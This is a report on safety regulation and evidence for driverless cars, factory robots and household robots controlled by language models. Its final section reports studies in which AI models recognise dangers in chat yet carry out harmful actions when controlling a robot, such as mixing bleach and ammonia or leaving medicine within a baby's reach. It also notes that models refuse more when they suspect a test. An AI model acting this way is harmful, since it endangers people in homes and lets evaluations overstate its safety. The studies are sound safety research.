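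The United States uses self-certification, in which the company itself checks and certifies that the car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. These cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) noted in March that the United States had no federal regulation of automated driving itself, so no federal standard covered how the car approaches a parked van. If state law allows, the company can start carrying passengers at once. A fault in the driving software may be discovered only when a car hits someone. The company then reports the crash, NHTSA investigates, and the company recalls the software.

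Which system prevents more harm depends on how often companies are wrong about their own cars. Suppose human drivers would have 10 serious crashes a year on a fleet's routes, while a good driverless fleet would have seven and a bad one 16. Without a review, a bad fleet would run for a year before being recalled. A year-long review that always catches bad fleets would prevent six crashes if the fleet is bad. If the fleet is good, the review leads to three extra crashes, because people keep driving in the meantime. The review therefore reduces crashes overall only if more than one fleet in three is bad. If it takes six months instead, delaying a good fleet adds only 1.5 crashes, and the threshold falls to one in five. These numbers are invented, and real reviewers would miss some bad fleets, but a quick review is clearly much easier to defend than a slow one.

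Software updates are difficult for both systems to handle. Waymo's school-bus fault came in a software update to cars already in service, so approving the original car would not have caught it. An authority could require approval for every significant change, but it would have to decide which changes are significant.

### What countries agreed in Geneva

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems. It voted twice on the same requirements, because two international agreements with different members govern vehicle standards. The vote counts below come from CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

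| | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Form | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global technical regulation |
| Vote | Unanimous, with more than half of the 62 parties taking part | 13 countries in favour |
| Major members | EU countries, Japan, the UK | The same, plus the United States, China and Canada |
| Start | About January 30, 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object | No common date |
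| Effect | Other countries that apply the regulation accept an approval from any one of them | None until a country changes its own rules |

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, while a UN official told AFP that it would be January 2027. The formal notice supports the later date. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the parties to the 1958 agreement on July 30 and gave them six months to object. The regulation takes effect as soon as that period ends unless more than a fifth of them object. That would take 13 of the 62 parties, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote. As of early December 2026, the regulation doesn't yet bind anyone, and a country may still choose not to apply it from the starting date.

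The 1998 agreement is looser. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member should start its process for adopting all or part of the text, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't. Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

Both texts require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for controlling risk from the first design until the last car leaves service. Internal and external auditors check these procedures periodically. The manufacturer has to test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulator is credible. It then has to write a safety case arguing that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk in its operational design domain. After launch, it must monitor the cars, investigate safety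 problems and report them to the authorities. Each car also carries a recorder for safety-related data.

The draft's requirements for driving are broad. One, quoted by Sidley, is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Read literally, this could mean that a single crash in testing is enough for an application to fail. Draft guidance described by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026) is more lenient. It would require the manufacturer to find the root cause of any collision during its real-world tests and, if the system had contributed, to show before approval that it had dealt with the problem.

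Another requirement is that after a collision, the car must stay where it is unless a road safety agent directs it to move. This would have ruled out the Cruise car's attempt to pull over in San Francisco in 2023. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade group, objects that the rule assumes such agents will arrive quickly, which they don't everywhere in the United States. The objection is fair for a car left in a fast lane, but it is a better reason to add an exception than to drop the rule.

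Neither text sets a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the regulations rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026)). The group has also postponed several topics, including remote assistance and system updates. An authority that wants to know whether a company has enough remote staff for a citywide power failure will therefore have no specific rule to rely on.

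### How good is a competent and careful driver?

The regulation defines adequate safety in words, requiring the system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper. Under draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer explains how it has applied this definition, and no method counts as better than another.

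A company could compare its car with a model of a driver, as Waymo does with its attentive-driver model. It could also list what good drivers do and show that its car does the same. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a version of this second method for automated lane keeping, where the standard is a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

These methods can give opposite results for the same car. A car that passes a parked van too fast can still match Waymo's model, because the model starts at the same speed. A driving examiner would mark the car down before anyone stepped into the road. The guidance seems too permissive here, because a company can choose a method its car passes.

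A manufacturer may also be able to choose which authority approves its vehicle. Under the 1958 agreement, other countries accept an approval without further checks, so a lenient authority could in effect decide for the rest. Agreed guidance would reduce the differences between authorities, but the forum will vote on it in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). That is probably about two months after the regulation takes effect.

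The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that nobody can measure whether a car is as safe as a competent and careful driver. It quotes NHTSA's admission that the necessary "data, methods, and metrics" do not yet exist, and would rather use the absence of unreasonable risk as the standard for now. But that standard is no easier to measure, since the hypothetical fleet with 14 serious crashes passed or failed it depending on what its critics counted as unreasonable.

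The British government considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The first British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, police crash records are unreliable in some areas, and crash totals arrive only after the decision to authorise the car. These are good reasons not to require a number before launch, but they become weaker once a fleet has driven tens of millions of miles, when a target for injury crashes would be practical. With or without a target, the minister must publish a yearly report on how the cars are performing.

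### The Cybercab inquiry

Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab in Austin on September 3, 2026, after telling NHTSA that the car met every federal standard that applied to it. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. Its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000 and reports that they have no permanently attached brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors. NHTSA is examining how far Tesla's certification depended on the company's decision that some standards don't apply to such a car.

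If a standard written for cars with drivers specifies how a brake pedal must work, it might not apply to a car without one, or it might require a pedal, in which case the car violates it. Tesla itself certified that its Cybercab, which has no manual controls, complies. Zoox, whose robotaxis also lack manual controls, instead asked NHTSA for permission and received it in July 2026, as Stan (2026) points out in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*.

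NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions, and Tesla answered. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of the reply contains no information. Only the regulator can therefore judge Tesla's reasoning before the result is known.

The inquiry concerns the Cybercab's certification. Whether NHTSA accepts or rejects it, the decision will not be evidence of how well the software drives, such as whether the car brakes in time for a pedestrian.

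Tesla may have broken rules that NHTSA intends to change. The agency has reviewed how 81 federal standards apply to unconventional vehicles, and Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that it has begun eight rulemakings in the past year, including ones on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors. One proposal would drop the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that no human can drive. The current standards remain in force until NHTSA finishes these rulemakings. If Tesla has violated one, the precedent of a company choosing which rules to follow probably matters more than the missing pedal.

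Press reports in July 2026 also described a planned federal rule on driving behaviour, which would address the larger gap. The rule will be hard to write because, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation notes, American law requires federal standards to be objective and measurable, so a general instruction to drive carefully would not be enough. The same requirement makes it difficult to turn a safety case into a federal standard, because a safety case is a document and not a property of the vehicle. The Alliance suggests that NHTSA could instead require safety cases through the kind of regulation it already uses for reports and records.

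### California and Congress

Some states decide whether a company may remove the driver. California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and opening a service to the public. Its Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend these permits, as it did with Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. The rules the department adopted in April 2026 opened the permit process to heavy trucks, let police cite driverless cars and set conditions for remote staff.

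A company can start in a state with less strict requirements. Aurora had been running trucks without a driver in Texas for more than a year before California allowed it even to test with drivers. Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. According to Sidley, the bill would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. It could remove California's permits before any federal equivalent existed, so its effect on safety would depend on what NHTSA required.

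Another bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, cleared a House committee in May 2026. Some headlines wrongly said the House had passed it. Committee approval only sends a bill to the full House, and the Senate must also pass it before it can become law.

### Britain, the EU and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to get type approval before unsupervised use. The government must then decide that it can drive itself "safely and legally" and authorise it. The Department for Transport has drafted ten principles for that decision. They include obeying traffic law, behaving predictably, responding to emergency services and not disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. If a company relies on comparisons with human drivers, its data should come from comparable places and represent sober, attentive British drivers, so Waymo's record in Phoenix would not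 be enough.

The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, according to the trade publication TaxiPoint. Until then, companies can use a pilot scheme. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) lists the approvals it requires: approval and registration of the vehicle, a special order allowing its use, a listing under a 2018 insurance law and, if the vehicle carries passengers, a further permit. The Vehicle Certification Agency assesses the safety of each application, and local authorities can reject services in their areas, which the Austin school district could not do.

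Companies could apply for passenger permits from May 15, 2026. Waymo, Uber and Lyft said they hoped to start in London before the end of the year, according to *UK opens door to robotaxis becoming commercial passenger services* (Bambridge, 2026).

Since 2022, EU type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles have required an audited management system, tests based on traffic scenarios, and reports from cars in service. They also limit each type of vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year across the EU (Europalov, a Norwegian legal database). In March 2026 the EU lifted this limit for systems that park a car by themselves, but not for robotaxis (Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026)).

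The limit restricts how many people a hidden fault can hurt, as removing the driver in stages does. But if each car drove 50,000 miles a year, 1,500 cars would cover 75 million miles a year, which is plenty to measure their rate of injury crashes. A limit that rose as this evidence came in would make more sense than a fixed one.

China helped lead the drafting of the UN text. In January 2026 its representative said that a corresponding Chinese regulation would build on the draft in more detail, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). So far, city governments have issued the permits for driverless taxis in China. Because China is not a party to the 1958 agreement, European approval will not let a company sell its cars in China, or vice versa.

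### Who pays when nobody was driving?

After an ordinary crash, an injured person usually claims against the driver at fault, and the driver's insurer pays. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian in the United States, there is no driver to blame, so the pedestrian generally has to show that a company was negligent or that its product was defective. That may mean paying experts to find a fault in software that the company controls. Koopman and Widen's proposal to hold the car to the standard of a human driver would make the claim much easier to prove. The pedestrian would have to show, for example, that the car ran a red light, but not why it did.

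Under Britain's 2018 law, the insurer of a listed automated vehicle compensates people injured while the car was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. If a robotaxi hits a pedestrian because it passed a parked van too fast, the insurer pays the pedestrian and may then pursue the developer over the software. The pedestrian doesn't have to wait for the two companies to settle who was at fault.

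The 2024 Act also makes companies answerable to the regulator. An "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the car drives and must keep its software up to date if the authorisation requires it. If nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator has general responsibility for problems during the journey. For example, the entity would answer for a dangerous approach to a parked van, and the operator would answer for a passenger stranded in a fast lane. The same business may hold both roles.

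The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that in an American lawsuit, an injured person's lawyers could demand a company's safety case and use its frank passages against the company. It wants the law to stop courts from treating internal safety analyses as admissions. The concern is reasonable, since engineers may stop writing down their doubts if each one could cost the company millions. But complete protection would hide the best evidence that a company knew about a danger and launched anyway. Perhaps the law could protect only the records of doubts that the company investigated and resolved.

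### Should a company judge its own safety case?

The UN text requires an independent review of the safety case, but doesn't specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants companies to be able to use their own staff, as long as those staff are separate from the development team. It argues that outsiders would need access to trade secrets, that there are too few qualified reviewers, and that waiting for them would delay cars that save lives. It also argues that no government currently has the expertise to assess these cases in the depth the text envisages.

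It also raises the question of who would be responsible if an outside reviewer approved a case and the car then hurt someone. Under self-certification, the manufacturer is always responsible. This is an advantage of the American system, but a country can keep it and still require a review by making the manufacturer fully liable even if a reviewer has approved the case.

The shortage of experts is a more serious problem. A regulator can't repeat thousands of simulations, and companies can usually pay engineers more than governments can. But a reviewer can find a weak argument without redoing the work. An experienced engineer with access to the safety case can ask, for example, whether a braking calculation uses the average delay or the slowest one. Governments will also find it hard to build expertise if companies never have to show them a safety case.

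An internal reviewer knows the system better than any outsider, but works for a company that loses money with every month of delay. Companies' record of judging their own safety is not reassuring. Uber's managers had evidence that their operators were using phones, and Cruise's account to officials left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Waymo's internal process looks far more careful, but outsiders still don't know the targets its cars have to meet, and rules have to work for the least careful companies too.

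The Alliance's alternative is for NHTSA to audit safety cases without having to approve them before launch. This would clearly improve on a system in which nobody outside the company has to read the case, but the audit might find the dangerous approach speed only after a car had hit a pedestrian. The rules could instead require a company to submit its safety case before removing the supervisor and then wait for a short fixed period, perhaps three months, in which the regulator could object. The fixed period would limit the delay for good cars, which is the main drawback of reviewing them.

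Checking should also continue after approval. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the UN rules a beginning and not the "definitive validation" of the technology. An approval certifies that an authority found the argument for a particular version of the software convincing on a particular date. It would be more useful if reviewers published their reasons, with trade secrets removed, so that people who share the road with the cars could see which doubts the reviewers raised and how the company answered them.

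## What keeps people safe beside a factory robot?

Factories have used robots without anyone supervising each movement since the 1960s. For most of that time, employers kept people safe by putting the robots behind fences, so nobody had to argue that the robots made good decisions. In a traditional robot cell, opening the gate trips a switch that cuts power to the motors, and the arm stays still until whoever opened the gate has left and restarted the robot from outside. A bug in the robot's program may ruin a car door, but it is unlikely to hurt anyone outside the fence. A driverless car needs a much longer safety argument because a city can't fence its cars off from pedestrians.

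A fence also keeps people from working with the robot. In collaborative operation, people and robots share a space, and *Trends of Human-Robot Collaboration in Industry Contexts* describes four accepted ways to protect the people. The robot can stop when someone enters, or move only as a person guides it by hand. It can also slow down as someone approaches, or limit its force so that any contact is harmless. Engineers set these force limits using data on pain thresholds, according to Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction*.

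Even a gentle robot arm can injure someone if it holds a sharp piece of metal, so engineers have to assess the tool and the workpiece as well as the robot. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, only implied this requirement, while the 2025 edition makes it explicit.

### Protection that doesn't depend on good decisions

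In these arrangements, people are protected by safety functions that are separate from the program that chooses the robot's task. A typical one cuts the power when a scanner detects anything within a set distance. Because this function is so simple, engineers can test it thoroughly and estimate how often it will fail. A common requirement is "performance level d", which allows between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million. A warehouse that runs 150 robots for 6,000 hours a year each, or 900,000 hours in total, would have about one such failure a year at the worst permitted rate. That failure would hurt someone only if they were in the robot's way at the time.

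The program that chooses the task can then be as complicated as its developers like. A neural network might send the arm to the wrong part, but the safety function would still stop the arm before it reached a person. Some driverless cars pair a planner with a checker for the same reason. This works better in a factory because an arm bolted to the floor can nearly always stop safely, while a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger.

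A safety function protects only against the hazards it was built for. A scanner that detects people will not stop a robot from putting a leaking container on a conveyor belt. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in 2011, according to Machine Design. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists cybersecurity among the other additions. An intruder who could change the safety settings could remove the protection without touching the robot.

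### How much distance the robot needs

A robot that relies on distance has to stop before a person can reach it. The rule for calculating that distance comes from a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Its requirements for collaborative robots are now part of ISO 10218:2025, as The Robot Report explains. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula as

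S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table shows the calculation for a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then needs 0.4 seconds to stop.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| S_h, the person's approach | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 + 0.4) s | 0.8 |
| S_r, the robot's travel while reacting | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.1 |
| S_s, the robot's braking distance | 1 m/s slowing evenly to zero over 0.4 s | 0.2 |
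| C + Z_d + Z_r, allowances for how far a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it, and for errors in measuring the positions of person and robot | Assumed | 0.2 |
| S_p, the protective distance | | 1.3 |

The distance the person walks makes up more than half of the total because they keep walking while the robot reacts and brakes. The rule assumes they are heading straight for the robot. This assumption is practical in a factory because the robot needs only 20 centimetres to brake. A car programmed to assume the same of every pedestrian on the pavement could hardly drive through a city.

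If the same robot slows to half a metre per second and brakes just as hard, it stops in half the time and needs a gap of only about 0.8 metres. It can then keep working at that speed as someone comes closer. A slow computer increases the gap needed. With the 522-millisecond average delay of He and Shi's research car, the robot would need 2.4 metres at full speed.

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the functional-safety standards require engineers to include the software's worst-case running time. An average would be the wrong figure here, as it was for the car passing a parked van. The assumption about the person's speed is weaker, because 1.6 metres per second is a brisk walk. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres before the robot stopped, which is more than the protective distance.

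The rule also makes robots stop when nobody is in danger. Most sensors can't distinguish a worker from an automated delivery cart, so the robot has to stop for both. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose using thermal cameras to tell them apart and allowing a shorter distance for carts. The cameras detected a person up to 4 metres away. Shorter distances would save time, but the safety function would have to classify what it detects. If it misclassified a worker as a cart, it would let the robot get too close. Clothing and helmets make this error more likely because they hide some of the body's heat.

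### Who gets hurt, and when

In July 1984, an operator at an American die-casting plant entered a hydraulic robot's cell without shutting off the power, and the robot pinned them against a safety pole and killed them. The operator had 15 years' experience, and many colleagues considered them among the best at working with the plant's two robots (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986, *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*).

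*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths over those 26 years. In 32 of them, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the worker. At least 24 happened during maintenance. The records describe the work in 17 of those cases, and in 12 of these the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In one case that government investigators examined, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed the worker.

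A fence does little to protect people who repair or set up robots, because they have to work inside it. Bainbridge observed that designers of automation leave people the work they couldn't automate, and freeing a jammed robot is usually part of that work. Layne recommends a complete shutdown and lockout, in which the worker turns off the power and locks the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. But an engineer often needs the power on to set up a robot or adjust its movements. An installer quoted in A3's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* says that this work takes deliberate attention from trained people who know its particular hazards. Safety during this work depends much more on human care than it does during normal production.

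Maintenance appears in the records of 42 per cent of deaths in the first half of the period Layne studied and 73 per cent in the second. Some of that increase may come from better records, because the descriptions became much longer from 2011. The type of robot appears in 91 per cent of the later records but only 53 per cent of the earlier ones.

Less serious injuries seem to have become rarer. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims and found that the yearly number fell by 51 per cent. They suggest that new safety standards and better technology both helped, but they can't tell from their data how much each contributed. They also don't know how many robots Ohio had, but factories worldwide were installing many more each year, so the risk per robot probably fell faster than the number of claims.

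About three-quarters of the Ohio claims involved "collaborative" robots, but that is weak evidence against removing fences. The researchers used the label for any claim involving tasks such as assembly, welding or material handling, so it covers much more than robots built to work beside people. Many of the injuries also had little to do with a robot's decisions. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting parts, and in at least 202 claims the robot had no power.

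*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) examines 77 severe accidents in the United States from 2015 to 2022. The injuries caused by stationary robots were mostly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The study recommends collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs, because a sensor that reliably detects a person in the doorway may still miss a hand near the gripper.

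### Robots that leave the cell

Mobile robots were involved in 23 of those 77 accidents, and the usual injuries were broken legs and feet. These robots move through places where people are doing other work, so their safety depends partly on the building and on how the employer uses them. According to ANSI, the American standard for mobile robots, R15.08, has separate parts for the robot, the complete system and the employer's responsibilities. A four-wheeled robot can at least protect people by stopping, as a robot arm can.

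A two-legged humanoid robot may fall over if its power is cut. If a machine 1.7 metres tall topples like a rigid rod, its head hits the floor at a speed of √(3gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the machine's height. This is about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. In the worked example, a person walking towards the robot may be right beside it by the time it stops. To keep them clear of a fall as well, the protective distance would have to increase from 1.3 to about 3 metres, or more if the robot were holding something out in front of it.

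The American company Agility Robotics had this problem with its humanoid, Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes an early version that fell if it lost communication with a safety controller outside the robot. The company then put a safety controller inside Digit that can override the main control system when that system has a bug or makes a bad decision. It also added a Category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down and cuts the power only afterwards, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. This gives Digit a chance to reach a stable position, much as a driverless car tries to reach a minimal risk condition. But the balancing software and the motors now have to work during the stop, so the safety function can't be as simple as a switch.

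Existing standards don't cover this danger. When BSI proposed a new one, it explained that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots does not apply to factories. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, which is still several stages from publication. A second part will follow, on installing and using the robots safely. The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public.

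### Taking down the barriers

In September 2026, Agility unveiled the Digit 5, a humanoid robot it built to work near people without physical barriers. All the earlier Digits it deployed worked behind barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's robots operate at nine customer sites, including a Toyota factory in Canada, and have logged more than 65,000 hours. Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, said that a warehouse can't give each of 150 robots its own plexiglass enclosure.

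Those hours are useful evidence about whether Digit can do its job and how often it falls. They are much weaker evidence that it can work safely without a barrier, just as Tesla's supervised miles can't show how its cars would do alone. Both records were collected with a protection in place that the company now wants to remove.

The Digit 5 uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Sitting is a sensible way to avoid falling, provided the robot has time to do it. But keeping its distance from people limits what the robot can do. For example, it can't hand someone a tool if it stops whenever they come close. Tech Briefs quotes the objection that a humanoid is valuable because it can touch things, and that this is difficult if its safety depends on never touching anything.

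The larger change is that protection now depends on a learned system's ability to recognise people. Performance level d limits how often the equipment fails, but a neural network can miss someone even when the equipment works as intended. NVIDIA, which supplies the computer for Digit's human detection, says its robot safety system builds on years of work for cars. That work should help with reliable chips and careful software development, but it doesn't show how often the network will miss a worker crouching behind a pallet. Agility wants a planned standard on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to require measured error rates and monitoring after deployment, the same kinds of evidence that a safety case for a driverless car needs.

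China plans to deploy humanoid robots in large numbers while its safety standards for them are still at an early stage. In June 2026, the government started a programme to put humanoids into regular use and build the capacity to deploy about 10,000 of them (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). On December 2, its industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026). The consultation is about whether to draw up these standards, so factories can't rely on them yet.

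The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027, sets a binding rule on learned safety functions. Manufacturers can still certify most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess any safety function with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The regulation also requires manufacturers to keep self-evolving machines within a defined task and space, similar to a car's operational design domain.

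The rule is less clear about a network that learns to recognise people before the robot goes on sale and never changes afterwards. A manufacturer could argue that such a network isn't evolving. But it can miss the crouching worker just as easily as one that keeps learning, so the case for an independent assessment is almost as strong.

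## Can a household robot work with nobody watching?

A factory can train its workers and keep everyone else away from its robots, but a family can't do that with a toddler or a frail grandparent at home. Force limits and protective distances would still help, but they control only how a robot moves. Homes contain stoves, knives and medicine, so a robot can hurt someone even while moving gently, for example by handing a toddler a knife. A household robot therefore needs a kind of judgement that a welding robot doesn't.

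### From a request to a moving arm

Suppose a parent asks a robot to clear the table after dinner. A frying pan that came off the stove a minute ago is among the plates, and a two-year-old is playing beside a chair.

In many current designs, a planner chooses the steps and other software moves the limbs. The planner is usually a language model that can also interpret images. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a planner that receives the request and camera pictures and replies with up to three simple actions, such as picking up whatever is at a chosen point in the picture. It then gets new pictures and chooses again. The movements can come from hand-written routines or from a vision-language-action model, the type of network that some cars use. Chang and colleagues point out that such models learn by copying demonstrations, which never show a robot refusing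 a request.

Developers want both parts to work in unfamiliar homes. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, highlights a model called π0.5 because it can work in kitchens and bedrooms that are new to it. In January 2026, the company 1X announced that its humanoid, NEO, would attempt tasks with objects it had never encountered, using a model trained first on internet video and then on robot data (1X, 2026).

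At the dinner table, the planner might start with the plates and then move the pan. A hot pan looks the same as a cold one, so the planner has to infer the heat from something else, such as a burner that is still on. If it fails to do this and puts the pan on a low stool to make room, the child could grab the hot pan, even though the arm moved slowly and never came near the child.

A household robot can cause harm by misunderstanding a situation, for example by setting a pan down where a toddler can reach it. It can also cause harm through force, by hitting the child with its arm or falling on them, or by obeying, for example if an older brother tells it to hand the toddler the pan. Weak motors and touch sensors reduce harm from force, but they don't stop the robot from gently setting a pan down in the wrong place.

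### Asking models about danger

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic safety" for the common-sense rules that nobody could list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy. The paper's ASIMOV benchmark, built at Google DeepMind, tests whether models can recognise when an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. Some situations come from hospital injury reports, and others are photographs of ordinary rooms to which an image generator has added a hazard, such as a small child beside the robot. The highest rate of agreement with human judgements was 84.3 per cent, which required giving the model a written list of safety rules.

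A second version of the benchmark used text, images and generated videos. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three best models at the time picked the most likely injury from four options in about 92 per cent of 319 written scenarios. Top models scored only 74 per cent when asked how a particular action would change the risk. When asked to point to objects a robot could safely handle, models broke the robot's stated limits, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kilograms, in 39 to 75 per cent of cases.

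Both versions score answers, so they measure what a model knows about danger and not what a robot would do. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) also tested only answers in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. They asked four chatbots from December 2023 which tasks on a list of harmful ones were acceptable for a robot. Copilot accepted one, Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. All four accepted taking away someone's mobility aid, which can leave a disabled person unable to move. The answers depended heavily on wording. Every chatbot rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

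Azeem and colleagues call a model unsafe for robots if it fails even once, much as engineers would ground a new aircraft if one critical part failed in an early test. The rule is reasonable for a robot that must work alone among disabled people. But the chatbots they tested are now three years old, and current models do much better when someone simply asks them about danger.

### Giving the same models an arm

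AI models refuse dangerous requests much less often when they control a robot. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested models on a physical robot with two arms. The five requests included putting a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster and a lithium power bank in a pot of water. When asked for instructions in text, the models refused 73 per cent of the requests. When they controlled the robot's grippers, they refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials. When they controlled the angles of its joints instead, they refused in 41 per cent of another 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the robot.

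When the researchers gave the models the same list of objects in simulation, the refusal rate stayed at 18 per cent. This suggests that the difference did not arise because the text requests named the dangerous objects while the robot had to recognise them. In the physical trials, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on bleach and ammonia 21 times and then tried to mix them 18 times. Sun and colleagues used only one wording for each request, so the exact percentages may not hold for other wordings. They also point out that models are more likely to refuse when they identify a situation as a possible test, so refusal rates in real homes could be even lower.

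In a larger test, Chang and colleagues built 91 simulated household scenes in which doing what the user asked would cause harm, such as closing a microwave door while a cat is in the way. They first had twelve models classify each request as risky or not, then had the models control the robot in separate runs. The table shows results for five of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Calls the request risky when asked | Refuses when in control | Causes harm |
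|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88 | 72 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93 | 72 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89 | 57 | 39 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96 | 13 | 63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93 | 3 | 3 |
| All twelve | 87 | 27 | 37 |

A robot can appear safe because it is too unskilled to complete its tasks. Qwen had a low harm rate, but it failed at the task in 94 per cent of the runs. Vision-language-action models also did little harm, for the same reason. When the researchers trained one of these models, π0.5, further on harmless versions of the tasks, it became more capable and its harm rate rose from 19 to 35 per cent.

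In about half of the harmful runs, the models never mentioned the victim or the hazard in their working notes. They did worst at poisoning scenes, such as a request to put a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach. They refused only 7 per cent of these and caused harm in 61 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 put medicine beside a baby while "staying clear of the baby", which guards against a collision but not against poisoning, and leaving the hot pan on the stool would be the same kind of mistake.

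The simulator doesn't model heat or poison, so Chang and colleagues count a dangerous arrangement as harm even though a real child might never touch the bottle. The rates are still high enough to matter. Nobody has measured how often household requests are dangerous, but suppose a family makes ten requests a day and one in a thousand is dangerous in the circumstances. A robot that did harm in 24 per cent of those cases would create a dangerous arrangement about 0.9 times a year in that home, and almost 9,000 times a year across 10,000 such homes.

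There is also a little evidence of property damage from tests on a real robot arm. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) describes a task in which GPT-6 Astra was asked to wipe an object with a wet tissue. The object was a bare computer memory module. Each of the paper's five tasks was run only once, so the tests show that such damage can happen but not how often.

### Would a second look help?

Models recognise most of these dangers when asked, so one remedy is to ask before the robot moves. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, reminding the models that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings cut harm from 37 to 30 per cent. A separate check on every plan, like the checkers in some driverless cars, might do more. It would also have to approve safe requests, because a checker that flagged every plan as risky would catch every danger but make the robot useless.

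One check at the start isn't enough either, because the child may walk in halfway through. Models rarely refuse partway through a task. On the physical robot, only 12 of the 214 safety refusals came after it had started. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can spot a dangerous action while it is happening, using 438 simulated or generated household cases. The paper also presents a two-level monitor that balances speed and accuracy better than the alternatives tested, but it still reports serious bottlenecks. No device as simple as a factory robot's scanner can detect that a medicine bottle is on the wrong shelf.

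### NEO and its remote operators

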